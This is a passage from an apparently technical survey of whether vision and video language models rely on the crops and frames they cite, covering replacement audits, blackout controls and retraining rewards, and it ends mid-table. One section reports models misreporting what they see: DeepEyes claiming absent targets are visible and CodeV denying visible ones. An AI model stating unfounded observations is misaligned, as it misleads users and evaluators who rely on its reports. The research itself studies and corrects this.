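A random crop may mislead the model as well as leave out the evidence. Suppose the lead is 0.40 before the call and still 0.40 after the real crop, but a random crop lowers it to 0.10. The Visual Evidence Gain is then 0.30, although the real crop added nothing. A random crop may also happen to contain the target, which makes the real crop look less useful than it was.

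Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, measured how often chance helps. Their benchmark has 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Real crops | 31.2% | 56.0% |
| Random crops | 23.7% | 25.7% |
| Random crops that exclude the target | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| No tool | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Excluding the target from the random crops roughly halved the score, so an audit that doesn't exclude it can seriously understate how much a model depends on its own crops. With the target excluded, both models also did slightly worse than with no tool. This suggests that the irrelevant crops misled them, though the difference is only about ten questions.

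Trying several replacements is safer than relying on one. Besides returning wrong regions, Liu and colleagues tried returning random noise and masking only the target. The effects on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner were relatively small each time. Wang and colleagues likewise found that DeepEyes's accuracy stayed within half a point of normal with random crops, noise or black images. These matching results make it much less likely that the finding for DeepEyes is due to the choice of replacement.

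All these tests give a model an input it was not trained to receive, so a drop in accuracy may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than dependence on the crop. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model that requests crops as usual but receives only a line of text saying that the image has been skipped. After training on 65,000 worked examples, this model averaged 71.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for a model trained on the same examples with real crops.

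The experiment shows that real crops gave this training no advantage on average. It can't show where a gain comes from, because neither version of the training improved overall on the untrained model, which averaged 73.9% on the same benchmarks when it answered directly. Shao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit comes from the text of the call, which states what to find and where. If they are right, the shortcut in the causal graph is a useful form of reasoning.

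### The access each test requires

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Turn the tool off | The ability to run the model with and without the tool |
| Replace every crop in a rollout | Control over what the tool returns |
| Replace one crop and measure its gain | Control over what the tool returns, the ability to restart from a fixed point, and the probabilities of the answer tokens |

All three also need questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues tested only open models. They note that closed models such as OpenAI's o3 expose neither token probabilities nor a way to change the crops the model receives.

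Chen and colleagues got around the second obstacle by giving closed models an external crop tool that the testers controlled. They tested nine models, some closed and some open, and replaced the crops with black images. On V\*Bench, the models scored 91.6% to 97.4% with real crops and 75.9% to 87.4% with black ones. On VisualNeedle, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56.0% to 12.0%, not far above the 7.7% it scored from the question alone.

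Both the question and the model therefore affect whether an answer depends on a crop. An audit based only on V\*Bench would make Gemini 3.1 Pro look largely independent of its crops. A test with an external tool also doesn't establish how a closed model uses its built-in tool, since the prompt and the format of the crops may differ.

### Are outcome rewards to blame?

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that outcome rewards cause the problem, because these rewards give a correct answer the same credit whether or not the model used its crop. They say that testing this would require training runs that differ only in the reward. Their results don't fully fit the hypothesis, since Mini-o3, whose reward depended on accuracy alone, has the largest calibrated share of the four models.

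Peng and colleagues have since run such a comparison. They count a visual call as spurious unless the real crop supports the right answer more than answering immediately does and more than random patches from the same image do. On V\*Bench, 87.4% of DeepEyes's calls and 40.7% of Mini-o3's were spurious, in line with the results of Wang and colleagues. Thyme made few calls, and 36.1% of them were spurious, so most of them helped.

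They then trained copies of one model with different rewards. After training on worked examples alone, 88.2% of the model's calls on V\*Bench were spurious. GRPO with an outcome reward lowered this only to 82.1%, while rewarding crops that pass both tests lowered it to 31.4%. In this experiment, the outcome reward failed to correct the problem but didn't cause it.

The spurious-call rate is biased towards the new reward, because both rely on the same comparisons. Peng and colleagues also stopped rollouts at the first call and compared the accuracy of the resulting answers when the model received the real crop or a random patch. Accuracy was 11.0 points higher with the real crop after training with the new reward, and 1.7 points higher after training with the outcome reward.

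## Removing or changing the video evidence a model cites

A video model can cite evidence by naming a time interval, a few frames or a box within them. Researchers can test the citation much as they test a crop, by changing what the model cited and checking whether its answer changes. The results are harder to interpret than with images because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, so removing a few may remove no information. Some questions also depend on the order of events, which no single frame shows. A model can answer other questions from one frame, or from the wording of the question.

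A model can answer many questions about a video from their wording alone. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 999 questions from NExT-QA, a set of five-option questions about real, everyday videos. The model answered 73.0% correctly with the video and 43.7% with every frame black, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing.

### Four interventions and a control

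Researchers mainly change video evidence in four ways:

- They remove it, by blacking out the cited frames or only the cited boxes, to see whether the answer needs them.
- They substitute other frames, from elsewhere in the video or from a different one. This avoids black frames, which are unfamiliar input, but the new frames may mislead the model.
- They shuffle or reverse the frames, which keeps every picture but destroys the order.
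- They withhold the whole video, usually by making every frame black, to see which answers the model can give without it.

A model may change its answer just because part of its input is missing, so a removal test needs a control that removes the same amount of video from somewhere else.

Even with that control, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. Suppose a model receives 16 frames of a girl in a garden and is asked what she is carrying. It answers "a red bucket" and cites frames 5 and 6. When researchers black out the bucket in those two frames, the answer stays the same. But the bucket is visible in 14 of the 16 frames, so the model may have relied on the other 12. It may also have based its answer on the garden, without using the bucket in any frame.

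Further edits can separate these possibilities. The table shows how three imaginary models would react.

| What the researchers black out | Can read the bucket in any frame | Reads it only outside frames 5 and 6 | Guesses from the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bucket in frames 5 and 6 | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| The bucket in all 14 frames | Answer changes | Answer changes | Same answer |
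| Other areas of the same size in those 14 frames | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| The bucket everywhere except frames 5 and 6 | Same answer | Answer changes | Same answer |

Removing the bucket from every frame shows whether the model ignores the bucket or can still get the same information from frames it didn't cite. The third row confirms that the answer depends on the bucket and not on how much of the image is black. The last row tests whether the model can use the two frames it cited, but a model that passes may still not have used them when it had all 14.

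### Blacking out what a model cites

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran the first three of these tests on models they had trained to reason in steps, each containing a sub-question, an intermediate answer, a time span and a box. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B on worked examples from two datasets, CLEVRER and NExT-QA. CLEVRER has simulated videos of colliding objects, and a program behind each question supplies the exact steps. NExT-QA has no such programs, so a larger model was given the correct answers and wrote the steps, and an object detector added the boxes.

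In the test, the trained model first answers normally. The researchers then black out every box it cited and run it again. In a third run, they instead black out boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames. They measure the share of correct answers lost in each blackout run and call the difference between the two shares the cite gap. The test needs no annotated evidence and no access to the model's internals.

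| What they blacked out | Correct answers lost | Lost in the control |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER: cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| CLEVRER: decisive objects, in every frame | 56.3% | 6.7% |
| CLEVRER: the whole video | 48% | – |
| NExT-QA: cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA: people and objects named in the steps, in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| NExT-QA: the whole video | 29% | – |

These figures combine five models on each benchmark, except for the test that removes named people and objects, which included only two models. One model trained on both sets of examples had a cite gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA, so the same model's citations can matter on one benchmark and hardly matter on another.

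On CLEVRER, removing the decisive objects made the model lose more correct answers than blacking out the whole video. This is probably because a video in which the objects never appear leads the model to a particular wrong answer, while with a black video it can only guess.

The usual check on cited boxes would not have revealed the problem on NExT-QA. The researchers ran an object detector on the cited frames and counted a box as a hit if its overlap with the detector's box was at least 0.5. The models' boxes were hits in 60 to 62% of steps, compared with 17 to 19% for random boxes. Even when every box was a hit, the cite gap was at most 1.1 points.

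Redundancy is part of the explanation. On average, the detector found the named people and objects in 14 of the 16 frames, while a citation covered only two. Removing them from every frame made the model lose nearly twice as many correct answers as the control did. Where the model had correctly accepted an option, it lost 18.0% of those answers, compared with 7.6% under the control.

It's less clear that the models look elsewhere when a cited box is blacked out. They usually cited a new box in the same frame, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy think fits the idea that the model finds the same content elsewhere. But a model that had found the object in another frame would presumably cite that frame, and the share of steps citing other frames was only two or three percentage points higher than in the control.

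Another possible explanation is that each set of steps appeared in the training examples once with the correct option and once with a wrong one, so the boxes did not distinguish the two. One of the researchers read 100 of these examples and found that the steps in 92 only located and described things. The trained models wrote similar steps. In a sample of 100 of their answers, the steps supported 50 of the 79 correct verdicts (63%) and 13 of the 21 wrong ones (62%), so a reader could not have used them to tell good answers from bad ones.

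A model can also have a positive cite gap when most of its boxes miss the object it names. The model trained only on NExT-QA examples had a gap of 3.0 points on CLEVRER, although just 15% of its boxes were on the object it named. When the control boxes happened to cover other objects instead of background, the gap fell to 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. Its answers were sensitive to losing any object, whether or not it was the right one.

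The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which writes no steps, also lost more correct answers when the researchers blacked out the annotated evidence than in the control. So on CLEVRER the boxes mark pixels that matter, but the model that writes steps may not use them to reach its answer. These results come from small models, and the researchers didn't test any publicly released model that cites video evidence.

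### When the interval is the answer

Temporal grounding is the task of finding when a described event happens, so the interval is itself the answer. Benchmarks usually count it as correct if its overlap with the annotated interval is at least 0.5. Overlap is the time the two intervals share divided by the time that either covers. If the annotation runs from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds and the model answers 15 to 25, the overlap is 8.7 / 11.8, or 0.74.

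A model can correctly answer when an event happens in a video without finding the event. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined this on Charades-STA, a benchmark of short videos of everyday activities. Always answering "0 to 10 seconds" gets about two thirds as many questions right as Qwen2.5-VL-7B does. When every frame was black, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave an interval for 12% of the questions. After supervised training on 2,400 annotated examples, it did so for 78%.

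Jin and colleagues therefore measure how much the model's confidence in the annotated answer depends on the event's frames. They never ask for a new answer, because a new interval could reflect either lost evidence or a different guess. For the query "another person is fixing a doorknob", they proceed as follows:

1. They calculate ℓ(*x*), the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the annotated interval when it receives the original video *x*.
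2. They black out the frames inside that interval, about 21 at two frames per second, and calculate ℓ(*x<sub>E</sub>*).
3. They black out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video, as a placebo, and calculate ℓ(*x<sub>O</sub>*). They average over three random choices.

The measure for one question is the difference between the two drops:

$$\psi = d_E - d_O, \qquad d_E = \ell(x) - \ell(x_E), \qquad d_O = \ell(x) - \ell(x_O)$$

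Suppose the log-probability is −0.5 with the original video, −1.4 without the event and −0.6 with the placebo. Then *d<sub>E</sub>* is 0.9, *d<sub>O</sub>* is 0.1 and ψ is 0.8. A model that reacts equally to every edit has a ψ of zero, however strongly it reacts. Visual Evidence Gain applies the same principle by comparing a real crop with a random one.

To measure what training changes, Jin and colleagues average the rise in ψ over the questions that both the trained model and its base answer correctly, and call the result Γ. Two training runs with the same recipe can differ by up to 0.23 by chance, so the researchers ignore smaller differences. They also generate new answers with either the event or the placebo frames blacked out. The last column of the table shows how much training changed the dependence of accuracy on the event in this test. The untrained model's accuracy was 69% lower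 with the event blacked out than with the placebo frames blacked out.

| Model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change in accuracy (points) | Γ | Change in accuracy lost without the event (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | +9.4 | −0.09 | −14.7 |
| GRPO, rewarded for overlap | +13.6 | 0.00 | −6.1 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 | +1.3 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 | −4.4 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 | +8.2 |
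| Jin and colleagues' method | +4.4 | +1.63 | +15.7 |

The first five models became much more accurate, but their confidence didn't depend on the event any more than before. The GRPO model still used the event, though. Of the questions it newly got right, it answered 88% correctly with the placebo and 24% with the event blacked out. When the researchers moved the event's frames to another part of the video, the three public models, TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, followed them 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the base model did, so some of their improvement comes from finding events better.

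Another part of the public models' lead over the base model comes from matching the annotators' habits. The TimeLens project re-annotated the same videos, and on the 870 questions in both sets, the lead disappeared under the new labels. TimeLens-8B, trained on labels from that project, had the opposite problem. Its accuracy under the original labels was 41.7%, but rose to 67.8% when every predicted interval was made eight seconds long with its centre unchanged.

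### Training a model to depend on the event

The model's own probabilities determine ψ, so Jin and colleagues can train on it directly. Let *r*(*x*) be the log-probability that the trained model gives to the annotated answer minus the log-probability that the base model gives it. For each edited example, the training minimises

$$\mathrm{softplus}\left(-\beta\,[r(x) - r(x_E)]\right) + \mathrm{softplus}\left(-\beta\,[r(x_O) - r(x_E)]\right) + \max\left(d_O - 1.25\,d_O^{\text{base}} - 0.10,\; 0\right)$$

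where softplus(*z*) = ln(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>), which is close to zero when *z* is very negative. The first term falls when the annotated answer becomes less likely without the event. The second falls when losing the event hurts more than losing the placebo frames. The third penalises a placebo drop much larger than the base model's. A further term, with weight α, is ordinary supervised training on the original video.

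Each part turned out to matter:

| Training | Γ | Drop with the placebo, *d<sub>O</sub>* | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term only | +0.54 | 1.65 | +6.7 |
| First and second terms | +2.05 | 0.49 | −3.8 |
| All three | +1.63 | 0.01 | +4.4 |

All three versions include the supervised term. When only the first term was added to it, the model learned to lose confidence whenever anything was missing. In a test without a placebo, this would have looked like dependence on the event.

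A Γ of 1.63 is large. It means that, compared with the placebo, blacking out the event cuts the average probability of each answer token to about a fifth of what it would be if training had changed nothing. In generated answers, this model's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 8.7% when the event was missing but stayed level when the placebo was used.

Most of that effect, however, is on whether the model answers at all. The model writes the interval between two tags, and the first token after the opening tag commits it to a time or a refusal. Γ was 0.79 on that token and 0.86 on the tags, but only 0.07 on the times. When the researchers forced the model to give an interval, blacking out the event still lowered its score, relative to the placebo, by 15 points more than it lowered the base model's. With supervised training, the difference from the base model was 5 points. A version trained only on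 the tokens for the times reached a Γ of 3.17 on them, so the method can affect the times too.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether the model responds to the query. In videos with two annotated events, they asked about the second event but kept the first event's interval as the answer to score. If the model follows the query, training should make the second event's frames matter more than the first's. This happened in ten of the eleven tested models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero or Time-R1. In models built on VideoChat-R1, the first event's frames kept part of their added importance.

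More supervised training raises accuracy but weakens the dependence. Increasing α from 0.25 to 1 raised the gain in accuracy from 2 to 7 points and halved Γ. Across five base models, the method's effect on accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +20.9 points, with the largest gain for TimeLens-8B. That gain probably reflects the labels more than an improvement in where the model looks, since changing the interval lengths alone had raised its score by 26 points.

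On QVHighlights, a second benchmark, the method did not improve the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and slightly lowered that of the other models tested. Adding the method to GRPO training with a small weight worked better, keeping nearly all of GRPO's accuracy gain on both benchmarks and reaching a Γ of about 0.9 on Charades-STA. Jin and colleagues leave open whether greater dependence on the event has other practical benefits, such as better performance on unfamiliar videos.

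### Changing the order of frames

Shuffling or reversing a video's frames can test whether a model uses their order, which blacking out frames can't do. In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) made these changes and counted how many previously correct answers changed. They used questions whose answers depend on order, such as whether someone carries out the steps of a procedure in a valid sequence. All 14 models received 16 frames per video.

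The table gives the share of correct answers that changed, averaged over shuffling and reversal, for five of the models. Yang and colleagues call the first type of question "faithfulness", meaning that the answer should agree with the video. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term in a different sense.

| Model | Questions about the video itself | Questions that also need outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
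| PLLaVA-13B | 1.2% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7% | 71.9% |

The results vary widely, and even Gemini 3 Flash kept nearly half of its correct answers to the first type of question after the order had changed. As a check, Yang and colleagues shuffled and reversed videos for questions that don't depend on order. Qwen3-VL-8B changed 9.0% of its correct answers to these questions, compared with 28.0% for questions that depend on order. So the test measures sensitivity to order, though some answers change merely because the altered video is strange.

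Eight models scored exactly zero on the second type of question. They may simply have given the same answer every time, which is a simpler explanation than ignoring the order. The order-dependent questions of this type ask for a yes-or-no judgement about a procedure, so a model that always said yes, or always said no, would be right on some videos and would never change its answer. Yang and colleagues also created the incorrect procedures by shuffling the steps. If the test includes those videos, shuffling them again would usually leave the procedure incorrect, so a good model should keep its answer.

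On 500 videos, accuracy with frames in their original order levelled off at about 16 frames, and sensitivity to order did not rise steadily between 8 and 32 frames. Selecting better frames may therefore do little for questions about sequence unless the answering model also learns to use their order.

### Does grounded reasoning predict generalisation?

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used object detectors and similar tools to check whether the video supported the visual claims in each step a model wrote. They report that models with a higher share of supported claims kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar videos and tasks, with a correlation of 0.83 over 24 data points.

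Those 24 points are not independent, because they come from eight models, each tested on three benchmarks. The models range from CLIP-ViL, with 151 million parameters, to GPT-4o, and the stronger ones tend to do better on every measure. On the STAR benchmark of short videos, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.99 between supported claims and the size of the accuracy drop, higher than the 0.81 that Rahman and colleagues report. Ordinary accuracy correlates with the same drop almost as strongly, at about 0.98.

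A correlation of 0.68 after controlling for accuracy is offered as evidence that grounding matters separately from accuracy. This evidence is weak because there are so few models and the two predictors rise and fall almost together. The share of supported claims also measures whether the steps describe the video correctly. The models tested on NExT-QA often cited the right person or object, but their answers hardly depended on the boxes.

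## Retraining models so that they use what they look at

Jin and colleagues used training to make video models depend on an event. Researchers have tried something similar with crop-and-zoom models by changing the reward, the training questions or how training assigns credit to the tokens that specify a box. Each attempt also tests an explanation for why crops go unused. For example, a better reward should help if the cause is that models are rewarded merely for producing a crop, while harder questions should help if the cause is that the training questions are too easy.

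The cleanest evidence comes from ablations, in which a team retrains its own model with one part of the training method removed, because comparisons with another team's model usually mix several changes. Retraining may improve where a model places its boxes, how accurately it describes its crops or how much it relies on them. An improvement in one doesn't guarantee the others, so it also matters which of them a team measures.

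### Crops that are enough on their own

Liu and colleagues argue that models learn to ignore the crops they request because training rewards the format of visual reasoning regardless of what the crops show. They suspect this happens early in training, when the model is still poor at choosing regions but already reasons well in text, so it learns to request a crop for the reward and then answer without using it.

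They test how much the crops matter by altering the reasoning trace in two ways. In one, they shift and rescale each box until it barely overlaps the original, then substitute the wrong crop and leave the text unchanged. In the other, they use GPT-4o to insert small mistakes into the text and leave the crops unchanged. The table shows the change in accuracy on V\*Bench, in points. The last row is the model they later trained themselves.

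| Model | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Retrained model | −17.8 | −3.7 |

The gap between the two columns probably exaggerates how much more the text matters than the crops. When a crop is swapped in a recorded rollout, the model can still answer from the description of the original crop, whereas a mistake planted in the text may state a wrong answer outright. The small effect of swapping crops does agree with other swap tests.

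Their remedy rewards crops that are sufficient and minimal:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, s\, \frac{\bar n}{n}$$

Here *s* is 1 if a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 if it can't. *n* is the number of image tokens in the rollout's crops, and *n̄* is the average of *n* over the group of rollouts. If the average is 400 tokens, the term is 2α for a sufficient crop of 200 tokens and 0.5α for one of 800 tokens. It is 0 for a tiny crop that misses the evidence, because *s* multiplies the whole term.

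The size term was needed to keep training stable. Without it, the model selected very large crops, sometimes the entire image, and called the tool repeatedly. The judge correctly rated these crops as sufficient.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same starting model with other rewards. With Pixel Reasoner's bonus for using the tool, the share of rollouts with sufficient crops collapsed. A reward for correctness and format alone did better, but worse than the new reward. This supports half of their diagnosis, since rewarding the presence of crops did make the crops worse. However, the same model judged sufficiency and supplied the reward in these runs, and the curves don't show whether answers depended on the crops.

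In the final comparison, GPT-4o served as the judge and could answer 75.9% of V\*Bench questions from the retrained model's crops, compared with 59.4% from DeepEyes's and 41.0% from Pixel Reasoner's. For questions about the relation between two objects, it could answer 55.3% from the retrained model's crops but only 19.4% from DeepEyes's.

The model's use of the crops improved much less. Wrong crops lowered the retrained model's accuracy on V\*Bench by 3.7 points, or seven questions out of 191. The published p-value of 0.0156 is exactly what we would get if seven answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, so the effect is probably real. But mistakes in the text also hurt this model about twice as much as they hurt Pixel Reasoner, and in both models the crops had about a fifth of the effect of the text. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, wrong crops lowered the retrained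 model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

The reward greatly improved what the crops contained but only slightly increased how much the answers depended on them. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent link between their faithfulness measures and accuracy.

### Crops that contain relevant evidence

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, reward each tool output separately. Their model, also called CodeV, crops images by writing short Python programs. After each one, a judge model receives the question and the returned image, but not the reasoning or the code, and decides whether the image offers any useful evidence. The score for a rollout is

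$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r_{\text{tool}}$$

where *r<sub>tool</sub>* is the average over its tool calls and has the smaller weight. A crop passes if it clearly shows one relevant object, even when the question concerns two. Large, cluttered crops usually fail, and obvious misuse of the tool earns a penalty. On tasks that don't require visual search, the tool reward stays near zero so that the model has no reason to crop for its own sake.

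To measure the result, Hou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether any crop in a rollout showed an object mentioned in the question. They call a rollout faithful if at least one crop did and the answer was right.

| Share of V\*Bench questions | Correct | Correct, with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% |

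About 80% of CodeV's correct answers came with a relevant crop, compared with 57% for DeepEyes. Thyme's low figure mainly reflects how rarely it zooms, because the measure treats never zooming the same as zooming into the wrong place. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, even CodeV produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop for only 13.3% of questions, although it answered 71.3% correctly.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a good crop doesn't prove that the model used it, so they replaced or removed every tool output on V\*Bench and recorded what changed. The table gives the range over four conditions: masked crops, noise, random crops and no image.

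| Share of questions with a change | Reasoning text | Later tool calls | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 0–1% | 5–6% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

CodeV clearly reacts to what its tool returns, but its answers changed in at most a tenth of cases, only a few percentage points more often than DeepEyes's. Hou and colleagues explain that CodeV often fell back on reasoning in text or answered directly, and reached the same answer. They conclude that it "genuinely relies on tool outputs". That seems a fair description of its reasoning, but most of its answers didn't depend on the crop.

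The CodeV paper also compares rewards, starting each run from the same model, which had learned from 333,000 worked examples. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model drifted towards reasoning only in text and averaged 67.5% on the perception benchmarks. CodeV's reward raised this to 69.7%. The comparison shows that CodeV's reward improves accuracy and keeps the model zooming in, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in relevant crops came from the reward and how much from the worked examples.

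### What a model claims to see in its crop

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model's text agrees with the crop, which neither of these rewards covers. When a model requested its first crop on V\*Bench, they returned either a crop centred on the annotated target or a random crop without it. They used a judge model to check whether the next piece of text described the target as visible. In further runs they returned a plain black or grey image.

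| | Denies a visible target | Claims an absent target, random crop | Claims an absent target, black image | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Zhao and colleagues trained FaithTwI in response. Recognition accuracy is measured on equal numbers of target crops and random crops, so a model that always claims to see the target scores 50%. DeepEyes almost always claims to see it, while CodeV almost never does, even though CodeV's training rewarded crops that show the target.

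CodeV's reward may help explain this. During training, the judge doesn't receive the text that follows a crop, so a false denial doesn't lower the reward if the model still reaches the right answer. The model can zoom again, and a second relevant crop leaves its average tool reward unchanged. This is only a guess, and the two teams' accounts of CodeV don't quite match. Hou and colleagues found that single-call rollouts dominated on V\*Bench, which is hard to reconcile with so many denials followed by another zoom. The two teams may have run the model differently.

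Four people checked the audit by labelling 672 samples without knowing which model had produced them. On replaced crops, they agreed with the judge about the model's claims 95.6% of the time. The judge was much less reliable at identifying whether a model's own crop contained the target, where its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Returning prepared crops avoids this problem because the researchers already know what each contains.

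DeepEyes makes false claims partly because it has usually chosen an answer before it receives the crop. When asked about the colour of a cart, for example, it wrote that the cart was green, picked the option "green" and only then requested the crop. On 88.0% of V\*Bench questions, its text before the first call stated or clearly implied an answer, and 95.2% of those answers matched the final one. Early answers can't explain CodeV's denials, since CodeV gave one on only 8.2% of questions.

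### How false claims grew during training

To see how the habit develops, Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training with its released code and tested the model every ten steps. Over 80 steps, its accuracy on V\*Bench without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The share of visible targets it denied seeing fell from 24.6% to zero, but the share of absent targets it claimed to see rose from 51.7% to 100%, so its recognition accuracy fell from about 62% to 50%.

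Zhao and colleagues infer that the training questions cause the problem, since the model can answer more of them from the full image as it improves. The timing fits, but two curves rising together in one run don't establish a cause. Another possible explanation is that DeepEyes's boxes mostly cover the right region, so "I can see it" is usually true during training, and a model that writes it every time is rarely penalized. The untrained model already made the false claim about half the time.

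### Training on questions where the crop still helps

Their remedy is to keep selecting questions that the current model can't answer reliably from the whole image. To create questions whose evidence is in a known place, they first use a segmentation model, SAM3, to find objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels in large images. A language model then writes questions about the objects' details. Further checks remove ambiguous questions and those a model can guess without the image.

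Before using a question, they have the current model answer it several times from the whole image, and several times from the whole image plus the correct crop. It calls no tools in either case. They keep the question if

$$\text{accuracy with the crop} - \text{accuracy without it} \geq \delta$$

If the model is right 30% of the time without the crop and 80% with it, the benefit is 50 percentage points. If it later learns to answer correctly from the whole image 80% of the time, the benefit disappears and the question is no longer selected. Only 22.6% of the questions checked during training were selected. For each selected question, the model starts with only the image and has to find the region on its own.

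This selection can be misleading when a model almost always zooms, because the model gets little practice at answering directly and its accuracy without the crop may look lower than it could be. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a small reward for correct answers made without a tool call. The reward applies only when at least six of a question's twelve rollouts are correct and at least three of the correct ones made no call.

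Two other parts of the training teach the model to say when it can't see something. The researchers make some training questions unanswerable by hiding the evidence. Before reinforcement learning, the model also trains on about 1,000 worked examples. In some of these, the first crop misses the target and is followed by a note that it missed and a request for another crop.

The resulting model, FaithTwI, raised accuracy on V\*Bench from 78.5% to 90.1% and on the 8K version of HR-Bench from 67.9% to 77.3%. People who labelled its responses to wrong regions found that it detected the problem and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner mostly continued as if the target were there.

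The ablations complicate the explanation, though.

| Training | Claims an absent target | Recognition accuracy | V\*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 2.2% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Without question selection or the reward for answering directly | 7.4% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Without the worked examples | 96.3% | 51.9% | 88.0% |

The worked examples account for nearly all of the improvement in recognition. Without them, the model still claimed to see absent targets almost every time, even though it was trained on questions where the crop had been shown to help, so harder questions alone don't produce truthful descriptions. The worked examples show the model exactly how to describe a crop and state whether the target is visible. Zhao and colleagues' claim that their method works without directly supervising the reasoning process is therefore true only of the reinforcement learning stage.

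Their explanation of DeepEyes also remains untested. An obvious test would be to take the model that has studied the worked examples, train it on DeepEyes's questions, and see whether false claims return. Zhao and colleagues did try those questions, but with the reward for answering directly in place, and the model almost stopped using the tool by step 13, so the run could not show whether false claims would return.

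There is better evidence that selection makes zooming more useful. We can apply Ma and colleagues' decomposition to FaithTwI's scores on the 8K version of HR-Bench. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 68.8% to 71.5% without the tool and from 62.4% to 77.3% with it. Of the 14.9 points it gained with the tool, only 2.7 also appear without it, and the other 12.2 come from the change in the tool's effect. By contrast, in the models that Ma and colleagues trained, most of the improvement also appeared without the tool.

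A version of FaithTwI trained and tested without any tool scored 70.6% on the same benchmark, so the questions alone don't explain the gain. Removing both question selection and the reward for answering directly lowered the tool-using version's score to 71.9%. Removing only the selection caused tool use to fall below 1% by step 24, because the remaining reward pushed the model towards answering directly. The two parts work together, so judging either by itself would be misleading.

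### Giving the box its own credit

All the rewards so far apply to a whole rollout, so a good box can lose credit and a bad one can gain it. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) introduces Observation Policy Optimization (OPO), which trains the choice of region separately from the rest.

The case for this retraining begins with an analysis of errors. With its zoom tool, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 88.0% of V\*Bench questions correctly. Of its 23 mistakes, 17 (about 74%) came from looking in the wrong place, and the rest from misusing a crop that contained enough evidence. After DeepEyes-style training, accuracy rose to 90.1%, and 15 of its 19 mistakes (79%) came from looking in the wrong place. These counts are small, so location errors hardly changed in either number or share.

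The model was also less certain about boxes than about words. The entropy of a token is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero when the model is certain, about 0.33 when two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when they are equally likely. The average was 0.522 for the tokens of a box, 0.229 for reasoning and 0.006 for the answer.

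High entropy doesn't always mean that the model is uncertain about where to look. If it splits its probability between coordinates of 412 and 418, the entropy of the last digit is high, even though both coordinates give nearly the same crop. The method partly accounts for this by discarding alternatives that overlap too much.

Training uses eight rollouts per question:

1. The model starts two rollouts and pauses at the first zoom request in each.
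2. A program scores how uncertain the box tokens are, relative to the text just before them. More uncertain requests receive more of the six remaining places.
3. For each new branch, the model keeps its text up to the request and chooses again. The program rejects boxes that overlap earlier ones too much.
4. Each branch receives its own crop and continues to an answer. Ordinary rollouts fill any places left over.

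Branches with the same opening can be compared fairly because they differ only from the choice of region onwards. A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and the crop, and rates the evidence as insufficient (−1), partial (0) or sufficient (+1). OPO standardizes these ratings within the set of branches, multiplies the result by a fixed weight, and applies it only to the tokens that name the box, the region's label and the image to crop. All other tokens receive the usual advantage for the whole rollout.

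Suppose that three branches of the street-sign question are the only rollouts. Leaving out the fixed weight, their advantages would be:

| Branch | Advantage for the box | Advantage for everything else |
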